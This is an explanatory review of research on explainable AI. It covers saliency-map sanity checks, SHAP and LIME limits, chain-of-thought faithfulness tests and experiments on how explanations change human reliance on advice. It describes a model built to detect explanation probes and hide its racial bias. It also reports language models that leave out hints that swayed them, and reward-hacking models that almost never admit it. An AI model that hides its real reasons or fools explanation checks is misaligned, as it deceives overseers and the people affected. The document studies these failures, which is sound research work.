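*The Explanation Game* (2019) therefore argues that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately, and that software shouldn't treat it as a technical detail. The average is a common default, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that there may be no case with the average output. Here the average is 0.25, which the model never outputs. A refused applicant will usually learn more from a comparison with a similar applicant who was approved.

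### Failed tests, and what researchers have repaired

The best-known test of heat maps of this kind, also called saliency maps, is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. They replaced a trained network's parameters, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively through the whole network. If a map describes what the network learned, it should then change a great deal. In a companion test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which left nothing sensible to learn, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

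According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of the field, Adebayo and colleagues observed that the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. Such maps can still look convincing because they pick out the edges of objects, as a simple drawing filter would. A doctor might see the outline of a lump and conclude that the model had relied on it, though a network that had not been trained to detect cancer would have produced a similar picture.

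*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that whether a method passes depends partly on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained more than one object and only one determined the right label. It highlighted the relevant object in a trained network and produced a visibly different map for a random network. Its original failure therefore did not prove that the method is useless everywhere. Developers now use the check on new methods, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for an image model designed to be easier to interpret. Passing shows only that a map depends on what the model has learned, and the map can still misrepresent the model.

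An organisation can also build a model to deceive the people who explain it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how. Both methods draw much of their evidence from a model's output on artificially altered records, so the researchers added a detector that could tell these from real ones. Their model used race to make decisions about real people, but switched to a harmless rule based on an irrelevant feature when it detected an altered record. The resulting explanations could make a racist model look harmless. One test used the defendant records behind the COMPAS debate.

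*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. More realistic artificial cases should also help, since the attack works only while the detector can distinguish them from real applications. A regulator who suspects a lender of cheating shouldn't depend on either defence, but could rerun real applications with only the recorded race changed. This would catch Slack and colleagues' model, as long as the detector still classified the edited applications as real.

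Explanations can conflict even when nobody has manipulated them. The article in Communications of the ACM reports a study in which leading methods regularly disagreed about why a model had produced its output. Most people who used the methods in practice had no way to settle the disagreement and might pick the explanation that matched what they already believed. The two-input example shows that some of these disagreements are harmless, because the methods measure different things. Others arise because a method fits the model badly or doesn't depend on it. A user can't tell from two conflicting bar charts which kind of disagreement they show, so software that offers several methods should state the comparison behind each one and how well it fits the model.

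In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that better engineering can't remove some of the limits. Their results cover SHAP and other attribution methods that divide the difference between the output and a reference value among the inputs, and that explain a sum of models by adding up the explanations of each model. For reasonably flexible models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some ordinary questions, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output.

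Suppose a model uses only the size of a lump and gives a score of 0.2 at 5 millimetres and 0.5 at 10. An explanation that divides the difference between these scores among the model's inputs must give size a share of 0.3, because size is the only input. But the score might still be rising at 10 millimetres, or it might have peaked at 8 and already be falling. The share is 0.3 either way, so the doctor can't tell from it what the model would do with a slightly larger lump.

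Many real models are well behaved, and on those a large positive SHAP share may be a good sign that raising the input raises the score, but the proof shows that this can't be guaranteed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. In the example, answering the doctor's question takes one extra run, with the size set to 11 millimetres.

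### Reasons that a language model states

Many language models now write out long step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces this text in the same way as any other text, by calculating which words should come next. Researchers have therefore had to test whether the chain of thought is faithful, meaning whether it is a direct record of how the model reached its answer, as it appears to be.

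To test whether an explanation is true of the model, researchers usually add a hint to a question and check whether the model reports using it. They first ask a multiple-choice question without the hint and record the answer. They then ask it again with the hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly influenced it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers for which the model reports using the hint in its chain of thought.

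Researchers at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The Anthropic team also studied models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward, and these mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Newer tests have found higher rates and wide variation. Young tested twelve publicly downloadable models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and collected 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. The share of these answers that acknowledged using the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was about 70% overall. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. The rate was 79% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36% when it was presented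 as the model's own earlier answer.

These figures depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and judge the replies. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, nearly twice Anthropic's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. The scoring method matters because a reply can mention a hint without acknowledging that it decided the answer. When Young scored the same replies to the professor hints in two ways, a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint rated 54% faithful, while a procedure that began by searching for phrases like "the professor said" rated 97% faithful.

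*CRoS* (October 2026) uses a stricter design. It counts only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then hints at a wrong answer. It also uses open questions instead of multiple choice, which makes the model unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance, so a switch to that answer is better evidence that the hint caused it.

People who see only the final answer learn even less. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 29% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but it might also be brevity, since final answers leave out most of the working. Either way, an applicant who reads only the final answer misses the hint's influence.

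Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text can't report everything in a huge calculation, so leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest false. When they replaced chains of thought that had failed the test with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one setting, so the text had at least contributed to those answers.

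In another experiment, they removed the hint from the question but gave the model the chain of thought it had written when the hint was there. The hinted answer still became more likely. This is good evidence that the model hadn't just settled on its answer and then written the text to justify it. But someone reading the text still couldn't learn the full reason the model chose C, because it left out the professor, whose opinion had shaped the argument that led to C.

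Zaman and Srivastava also asked the same questions many times. With the professor hint, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen attempts, while two others stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference with the other hints they tried on these models. The result supports their point that models sometimes leave out a hint they could have reported. But a patient or a loan applicant normally gets only one explanation and won't know whether it mentions the real cause.

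Other tests check whether a model's answer depends on its stated steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of sixteen models. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were needed for the answer. For o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained specifically to reason, the share was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. An unnecessary sentence may still be true of the model, which might have had several sufficient reasons. But the medical result suggests that a doctor shouldn't assume a model needed every reason it lists.

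In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's monitorability, roughly how well others can detect misbehaviour from its written reasoning, was lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When an incomplete explanation is enough

Hint tests are designed to detect omissions, so they can make an explanation look worse than it is. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much explanations help predict a model's answers. They gave 18 language models short descriptions of people and asked for a judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and an explanation. Other language models then predicted each model's judgement of a similar person from the same dataset, with and without seeing the explanation. A faithful explanation should reveal what the model bases its judgements on and so make its next one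 easier to predict.

The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises the accuracy of predictions from 80% to 85% removes a quarter of the errors, so its gain is 0.25. Every model's explanations improved predictions, with gains from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. The explanations therefore seem to contain some information about the model that an outsider couldn't get from its answer alone.

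But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, which violates that principle. A preference for saving the women would fit both choices.

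Some kinds of explanation are easy to check one at a time. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked language models for counterfactual explanations of their own predictions, then made each suggested change and ran the model again. Larger models were much better at naming changes that altered the prediction. A bank can run this test on a single loan application in seconds, before it sends the letter.

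Jacovi and Goldberg accept that no explanation short of the whole model will be perfectly faithful. They want researchers to establish how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of case, so that people can decide whether it is faithful enough. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, go further and value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision, such as whether to do a biopsy. That is a sensible standard for a doctor who wants to treat patients well, but it wouldn't satisfy a court that asked why she did the biopsy, because an explanation can improve decisions without being true of the model, as the example of the highlighted commas shows.

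An incomplete explanation is good enough if what it omits wouldn't change the answer to the person's question. Suppose a bank's model uses thirty facts, and the bank tells an applicant only that a missed payment led to her refusal. To check whether that is enough, the bank can remove the missed payment from her file and run the model again. If the model now approves her, she has learned something true and useful, and the other 29 facts would mostly be a distraction. If it still refuses her, the explanation omits something she needs.

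The same letter may be inadequate for a regulator who suspects discrimination. If the applicant's postcode lowered her score slightly, leaving it out of the letter does little harm to her plans for reapplying, but it could remove the evidence the regulator is looking for. The bank may also have a motive to leave it out, so the regulator needs to choose for herself which facts to change.

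## How explanations change people's reliance on a machine's advice

A doctor who reads a model's explanation before deciding on a biopsy may change her decision because of it, whereas a refused applicant reads one after the bank has decided. Even an explanation that describes the model accurately can do harm if it persuades her to follow a wrong score. Researchers can't detect this reliance by counting how often people agree with a machine, because people might have reached the same decision without it. For example, a doctor who had already decided on a biopsy isn't relying on a model that then recommends one.

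### Two measures of reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to decide twice, first on their own and again after seeing the machine's advice. They set aside the cases in which the person and the machine initially agreed. If a task has only two possible answers, then in every remaining case either the person was wrong and got correct advice, or the person was right and got wrong advice. They calculate a separate rate for each of these two situations.

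Correct switching = cases in which the person was wrong and switched to correct advice ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was correct

Correct resistance = cases in which the person was right and kept their answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues use two rates to measure reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to the machine's correct advice, and a low rate means underreliance. Relative self-reliance is how often people whose first answer was right keep it when the machine's advice is wrong, and a low rate means overreliance. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse, so a person has to tell good advice from bad to score well on both.

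Suppose a group of doctors assesses 100 scans for which the hospital already has biopsy results. They agree with the model from the start in 70 cases and are right in 60 of those. They disagree with it in the other 30, where the model is right in 20 and the doctors in 10. A second group makes the same first judgements but also sees an explanation with the model's advice.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
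|---|---|---|
| Doctors wrong, model right (20 cases): switched | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |
| Doctors right, model wrong (10 cases): resisted | 7 (70%) | 3 (30%) |
| Followed the model in the 30 disputed cases | 15 | 23 |
| Correct final decisions in all 100 cases | 79 | 79 |

The explanation changes eight of the doctors' decisions, four from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. A hospital that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanation had no effect. Schemmer and colleagues think it makes a major ethical difference whether a machine's advice led someone to make a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

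The accuracy comes out equal only because of the mix of cases. The explanation raises correct switching by 20 percentage points and lowers correct resistance by 40, so the gains and losses cancel when the model is right in twice as many disputes as the doctors. If the model were right in 25 of the 30 disputes, the explanation would add five correct decisions and lose two. If the model were right in only 15, it would add three and lose six. The same effect on people can therefore look like a success or a failure, depending on how accurate the model is and which cases the researchers choose.

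### Experiments that used both measures

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on people who had to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They analysed the answers of 199 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Everyone judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from a model. About half the participants also saw a LIME explanation, which highlighted the words that had influenced the model most. The model was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked reviews so that it judged only half of them correctly, which gave them enough wrong advice to study.

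Correct switching rose from 29.6% without explanations to 38.9% with them, a borderline result (*p* = 0.05). Correct resistance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations didn't simply make people follow the model more often, since that would have lowered resistance significantly too. This conclusion is too confident because, with so few participants, the data are also compatible with a fall in resistance of about ten points, which would cancel the gain in switching.

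People in this experiment were also poor at the task. On their own they were right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With advice, the group that saw explanations improved on its first answers by 2.5 percentage points, while the group without explanations got 1.6 points worse. This difference was significant, but the groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. Highlighting may therefore have helped people who could hardly do the task accept somewhat more good advice.

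Other experiments with the same measures have had different results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports results close to the invented example. Explanations that included similar cases led to more correct switching than feature attributions did, by an estimated 0.3 to 32.9 percentage points. But they also led to less correct resistance than no explanation did, by an estimated 1.0 to 24.6 points. These ranges are very wide, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

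In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images with advice from a model. Explanations alongside confidence scores, which show how sure the model is, made people better at resisting wrong advice but worse at accepting correct advice. This display made people more sceptical, perhaps because a low confidence score is itself a reason for doubt.

Earlier studies of feature attribution had equally mixed results. Schemmer and colleagues list five experiments in which people saw attributions for individual cases. Two found that the attributions improved reliance, two that they made it worse, and one found no effect. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, also cites many studies in which explanations made reliance less appropriate.

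### Accepting advice whether or not it is right

Many early studies gave people a machine that was much better at the task than they were. Anything that made people follow its advice more often would then also make them more accurate, so an improvement didn't show that they had understood the explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using AI that was about as accurate as the people it advised. Crowd workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's advice, and others also saw explanations.

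People did better with AI help than without it, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was correct or not, which left accuracy about the same. If a person and a machine are equally accurate, each is right in the same number of cases where they disagree, so deferring to the machine more often corrects as many errors as it introduces.

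A bank that tested its explanations only with a very accurate model could mistake its loan officers' greater agreement with the model for better judgement. The officers would make fewer errors because they followed the model more often. If the model later became less accurate, perhaps because a recession changed who repays loans, the same habit of agreeing would lead them to make more errors.

### Understanding a model without catching its mistakes

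*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more easily when they can follow its whole computation. In four experiments, 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model.

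The researchers varied the model's presentation in two ways. The model used either two facts about an apartment, its floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Participants saw either the weights, such as 350,000 dollars for each bathroom, or only the predicted price. All four versions predicted the same prices for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from the presentation.

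In the first experiment, 1,250 people each assessed twelve apartments. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the selling price themselves. Another group had no model. The first ten apartments were ordinary. The researchers invented the last one, a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, to make the model err. The model adds its 350,000 dollars for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it sets the price much too high.

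People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following it more closely would have made them more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to normal American levels, produced the same results.

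In the third experiment, a thousand people priced all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, those who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes about as well as everyone else. Perhaps people had already noticed the odd layout while pricing the apartments themselves.

To test this idea, the researchers gave half of the 800 people in the fourth experiment a warning in red that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the model's weights again stayed closer to its bad predictions than those who didn't, but there was no significant difference among people who got the warning. The weights seem to have drawn people's attention away from the apartment itself.

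These results cast doubt on the hope, which Hatherley and colleagues expressed about medicine, that people will make better use of a simpler model. They also show that seeing a model's weights can help a designer find its faults without helping people use its advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could invent the apartment with three bathrooms because they had read the weights and seen what would go wrong, but someone pricing one apartment after another may be better off without the weights on the screen.

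The amount of detail also affected accuracy. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights made less accurate estimates for ordinary apartments than any other group with a model. However, the experiments covered only one kind of model and one task. People who saw the two-feature model could also see six facts that it ignored, so some may have thought it too crude to follow closely.

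### Explanations that language models write

An explanation in prose is easier to read than a list of weights, but people have similar trouble using it to find mistakes. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues published an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations increased people's reliance on both its correct and its incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the model provided sources. They could therefore use contradictions as a warning, but had no such warning when a wrong answer came with a consistent explanation.

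Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, studied advice that combines several kinds of data. Their 240 participants had experience buying or assessing used cars, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. Participants saw advertisements for used cars and were asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, judged each car once from the photographs, once from specifications such as mileage and age, and once from both together. The judgement based on both was the advice, and it was correct for 75% of the cars, according to three independent experts.

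Some people saw only this overall advice, while others also saw the separate judgements from the photographs and the specifications. Half of each group also got explanations in ordinary prose. The table's last two columns show percentages calculated from the researchers' counts and rounded to whole numbers.

| What people saw | Correct final decisions | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
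|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall advice and separate judgements | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Overall advice with an explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| All three judgements, each with an explanation | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Explanations raised the share of correct final decisions by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall advice, and by 3.8 points for people who also saw the separate judgements. Mishra and colleagues call this an increase in appropriate reliance, by which they mean only that more final decisions were correct. They didn't record what people would have decided alone, so we can't calculate from their results how often people were right to switch to the advice or to resist it. The statistical evidence is also modest, because the improvement passed the planned one-sided test but would have been borderline in a two-sided test.

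People could have become more accurate just by agreeing more often with a machine that is usually right. With the fullest display, they followed correct advice 9.6 percentage points more often than with the plainest, and wrong advice 8.4 points more often. Since the advice was right three times out of four, their accuracy rose by 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4, or about 5.1 points. If the advice had been right only half the time, the same changes would have raised it by 0.6 points. Mishra and colleagues accordingly found no sign that the fuller displays helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

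Even with the fullest display, people were right less often than the model. Across the whole experiment, they overrode its advice in 30.5% of cases, and the advice was correct in about two thirds of those cases.

When the separate judgements from the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing them made people follow correct advice more often (80% instead of 71%) but override wrong advice less often (25% instead of 38%). Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the model was correct 75% of the time whether or not the judgements agreed. Showing people that the judgements conflicted made no difference to their decisions. The conflict might have been useful as a warning, but the screen included no explanation of what it meant.

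### Why people follow explained advice

One possible reason explanations can increase reliance is that people treat them as a sign of the machine's competence and accept its advice without weighing the reasons given. If so, an explanation with no content should increase reliance nearly as much as a real one.

Malin Eiband and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a prototype that recommended food. They divided 30 people into groups that saw no explanation, a real explanation, or a "placebic" one, which had the form of a reason but contained no information. People reported about as much trust with the placebic explanations as with the real ones. The experiment was small, though, and reported trust doesn't reliably predict what people do. In the hotel review experiment, people with and without explanations gave the model almost identical trust ratings (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), but those with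 explanations switched to correct advice more often. In the first apartment experiment, people were slightly more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box but didn't follow it more closely.

The sign-of-competence account fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations raised acceptance of both good and bad advice. It also fits the used-car case, where two matching judgements looked like independent confirmation even though both came from the same model and could share its errors. But it can't explain everything, because people in Kim and colleagues' experiment noticed contradictions. If only the presence of an explanation mattered, an inconsistent one would have increased reliance as much as a consistent one.

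People may also use explanations to avoid the effort of checking advice. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter checks an application only while she is unsure enough for the effort to be worthwhile. An explanation could make her feel sure enough to stop without making the advice any more accurate. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that people who get long written explanations tend to believe the ones that sound plausible, without examining closely whether they are accurate or make sense.

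A false feeling of understanding would make this worse. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues studied how people without technical training interpret SHAP explanations of individual predictions, observing 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 crowd workers online. Participants formed a general picture of the model from these single cases and rated how well they understood it. Their ratings fell after the researchers tested that understanding. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and people commonly have it about zips and bicycles too, until someone asks them to explain how one works. A doctor who has this illusion about a model has no reason to investigate further, and nobody tests her understanding during a clinic.

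The effort-saving account would explain why people in the third apartment experiment did better. They had already priced each apartment themselves, so they couldn't use the weights to skip that work. But deciding first doesn't reliably protect people. Participants in the experiment on explanation styles must also have decided first, because correct resistance was calculated by comparing their first and final decisions, yet explanations with examples still lowered correct resistance.

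*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who made more use of an AI's explanations said they relied on it more, while people who made more use of the underlying evidence said they relied on it less. These are correlations, so reading the evidence may have made people more critical, or people who already trusted the AI may simply have been satisfied with its explanation. A better test of the effort-saving account would measure how long people study the case itself with and without an explanation.

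Finally, an explanation may direct people's attention to the wrong features. The best evidence for this is the fourth apartment experiment, in which a one-line warning about the layout removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. This experiment also helps rule out another account of the earlier results. In the first two experiments, people who understood the model well correctly guessed that it would predict a very high price, and that guess might have influenced their own estimate. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and people who saw the weights but no warning still did worse.

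These mechanisms should lead to different mistakes. If people take explanations as a sign of competence or use them to save effort, they should accept more advice of every kind, as Bansal and colleagues found. If explanations misdirect attention, most of the mistakes should occur in unusual cases where the explanation omits the decisive fact. This happened with the apartments, where people who saw the weights followed the model more closely only when the layout was strange. More than one mechanism could operate in the same clinic. A heat map might lead a doctor to look at the edge of a lump and miss a second lump elsewhere, and also make her quicker to agree with the score.

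### Lay people and professionals

All the experiments described so far whose participants are known used lay people, most of them paid volunteers recruited online. This is typical of the field. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and 20 of them used novices. A crowd worker who judges hotel reviews for a small bonus has little knowledge to check an explanation against and little reason to try, whereas doctors know far more and have far more at stake.

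In an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After judging some cases without AI, they saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. One biased model diagnosed pneumonia because a patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

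Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help raised or lowered that figure.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points that the clinicians lost with the biased model, and even that could be due to chance. They should have been most useful with this model, because they could reveal that it was relying on parts of the X-ray with no bearing on the diagnosis. Medical training therefore did not enable the clinicians to use these explanations to guard against bad advice.

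Clinicians who saw heat maps did no worse with the biased model than those who saw only its predictions, which doesn't fit well with the idea that explanations do harm by making a machine look competent. A simpler possibility is that the clinicians couldn't tell what a suspicious heat map looks like. A doctor who rarely sees heat maps doesn't know how much stray colour is normal in one from a good model.

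Expertise may still help when an explanation uses terms people know. In the used car experiment, participants who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often. But Mishra and colleagues cite studies of medical imaging in which more detailed output mainly helped the less experienced. Experts may be better able to check a machine's reasons but have less to gain from them.

A hospital therefore can't predict how an explanation will affect its own doctors from experiments on apartments or hotel reviews. It could find out by giving them old scans with known results and recording their decisions before and after they see the model's advice, with an explanation for some doctors and none for others. A good model makes few mistakes, so an ordinary sample of scans would contain too little wrong advice to measure how often doctors rightly reject it. The hospital would have to seek out scans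 that the model got wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews, and then adjust the results for how rare such scans are in the clinic.

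## Whether explanations improve decisions: the theoretical limit and the pooled results

Suppose the hospital runs this test, and the doctors who see explanations make two more correct decisions per hundred scans than those who don't. That result is much better if explanations could have added at most three correct decisions than if they could have added ten. Guo and colleagues measure an explanation's value by how much it improves a specified decision. They worked out how to estimate the maximum improvement, largely before any doctor has seen the explanation.

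They begin by specifying the decision: the possible actions, the possible states of the patient, how common each state is, and a score for every combination of action and state. They also need past cases with known outcomes to estimate how often patients with a given kind of scan are ill. With these they can calculate three values.

The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain from looking at individual cases. It is how much higher an ideal reasoner would score with each patient's scan and record than without them. This reasoner knows exactly how scans and records relate to illness and always picks the action with the best expected score. Without a patient's scan and record, the reasoner can use only how common the illness is, and so has to treat everyone alike.

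The complementary value is the part of this gain that people don't already achieve with their own judgement. To estimate it, researchers collect doctors' decisions without explanations, then calculate how much better an ideal reasoner could do with the scans than with those decisions alone. If the doctors already use the scans perfectly, an explanation can't improve their decisions.

The behavioural value of an explanation is the average score of doctors who see it minus that of doctors who don't, in a randomised experiment. It is negative if the explanation makes doctors' decisions worse.

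In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends estimating the values in this order. If either of the first two is small, an experiment with people will probably find little effect, and nobody will know whether the explanation or the task is the reason.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Software usually calculates an explanation from a model's inputs and its prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation is worthless to an ideal reasoner who already has both. In symbols,

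R(inputs, prediction, explanation) = R(inputs, prediction)

where R is the best expected score that anyone could achieve with the information in the brackets.

The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s. If someone can derive one piece of information from another without learning anything more about the patient, the derived information can't support better decisions than the original. Anyone with the inputs and the prediction can run the explanation procedure, so having the explanation as well can't be better than having only those two. It can't be worse either, because the reasoner is free to ignore the explanation.

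The same argument applies to the prediction. A model calculates its risk score from the scan and the record, so an ideal reasoner who has both doesn't need the score. Diagnostic models are still useful because real doctors can't extract everything that a scan contains, and explanations may be useful for the same reason. The theorem therefore implies that an explanation can improve decisions only by helping people use information that was already in front of them.

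Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation could improve a doctor's decisions. First, she may miss some of the information in a scan, and find it easier to learn what a heat map indicates about illness than to learn the same thing from the pixels. Second, she may judge the patient's chances correctly but choose badly, perhaps because she is short of time. An explanation could then help her decide whether to trust the model, if she compares the features it highlights with those she thinks matter.

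A person who knows nothing about the subject can't make that comparison. If she doesn't know how lumps relate to cancer or how often the model is right, learning that the edge of the lump raised the score gives her no reason to accept or reject the prediction. She would need a more direct statement, such as the probability that it is correct. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as part of explainable AI.

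The theorem also relies on two assumptions that often fail in practice. The first is that the decision-maker has all the model's inputs. If the model received a blood test that the doctor never saw, an explanation that mentions the high calcium level gives her new information that even an ideal reasoner in her position could use, though showing her the blood test would do at least as well. The second is that she already knows how the inputs relate to illness. An example-based explanation that shows five similar scans with their biopsy results would add nothing for an ideal reasoner, but a real doctor could learn from it because she may never have seen five scans like these.

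The formal proof requires that the same inputs and prediction always produce the same explanation. LIME doesn't meet this requirement, because it greys out patches of the scan at random. The conclusion still holds, because the random choice of patches is unrelated to whether the patient is ill and so can't help anyone find out.

### A biopsy decision with 100 patients

Guo and colleagues use the decision whether to biopsy a patient as their main example. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Not doing one scores a fixed value between 0 and 1, which they set at 0.5 for their demonstration. At 0.5, a biopsy is worthwhile only if the patient is more likely than not to be ill.

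In a hypothetical sample of 100 patients, 30 are ill. The scans look suspicious for 40 patients, of whom 26 are ill, and unsuspicious for the other 60, of whom 4 are ill. Nobody can tell from the scans which patients within each group are ill.

| Who gets a biopsy | Biopsies | Ill patients found | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 + 100 × 0.5 = 50 |
| Everyone | 100 | 30 | 30 + 0 = 30 |
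| Everyone in the suspicious group | 40 | 26 | 26 + 60 × 0.5 = 56 |
| Half of the suspicious group (the doctor alone) | 20 | 13 | 13 + 80 × 0.5 = 53 |
| The suspicious group and 15 others (the doctor with an explanation) | 55 | 27 | 27 + 45 × 0.5 = 49.5 |

Without the scans, an ideal reasoner would test no one and score 50. With them, the reasoner would test the suspicious group and score 56, so the theoretical value of the scans is 6 points. The doctor on her own is too cautious, testing only half of the suspicious group and scoring 53. She already gains 3 of the 6 points, so an explanation can add at most 3.

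It can take away more than that. In the last row, the explanation leads her to test everyone in the suspicious group, which is right, but also 15 people from the other group, only one of whom is ill. Her score falls by 3.5, to 49.5, less than she would have scored by ignoring the scans and testing no one.

But she also finds 14 more ill patients than she did alone. Whether this is a worse result depends on how bad it is to leave an ill patient untested compared with doing a needless biopsy. Most hospitals would consider leaving an ill patient untested much worse, so they would set the score for not testing well below 0.5. If they set it at 0.2, the same change in her behaviour would raise her score from 29 without the explanation to 36 with it, out of a possible 38.

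If they set it at 0.05, the best policy would be to test everyone, because even the unsuspicious group has about a 7% chance of illness. The scans would no longer affect the decision, so no explanation of them could improve it. A hospital therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is before it can work out how much an explanation could help. If people can't agree on this, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of scores and reporting the worst case.

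The limit of 3 points also assumes that the doctor knows nothing relevant beyond the scans. In the example she has no such knowledge, since 65% of the patients she tests are ill, the same share as in the whole suspicious group. But suppose she knows the patients' family histories, and 18 of the 20 she picks are ill. She then scores 58, above the supposed maximum of 56. An explanation that persuaded her to test the whole suspicious group would lower her score by 2 points, although that would be good advice for someone who had only the scans.

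Guo and colleagues propose checking for this by giving the ideal reasoner the doctor's decisions as well as the model's inputs and seeing whether the best possible score rises. If it does, the doctor has information that the model's inputs lack, and the limit has to account for it.

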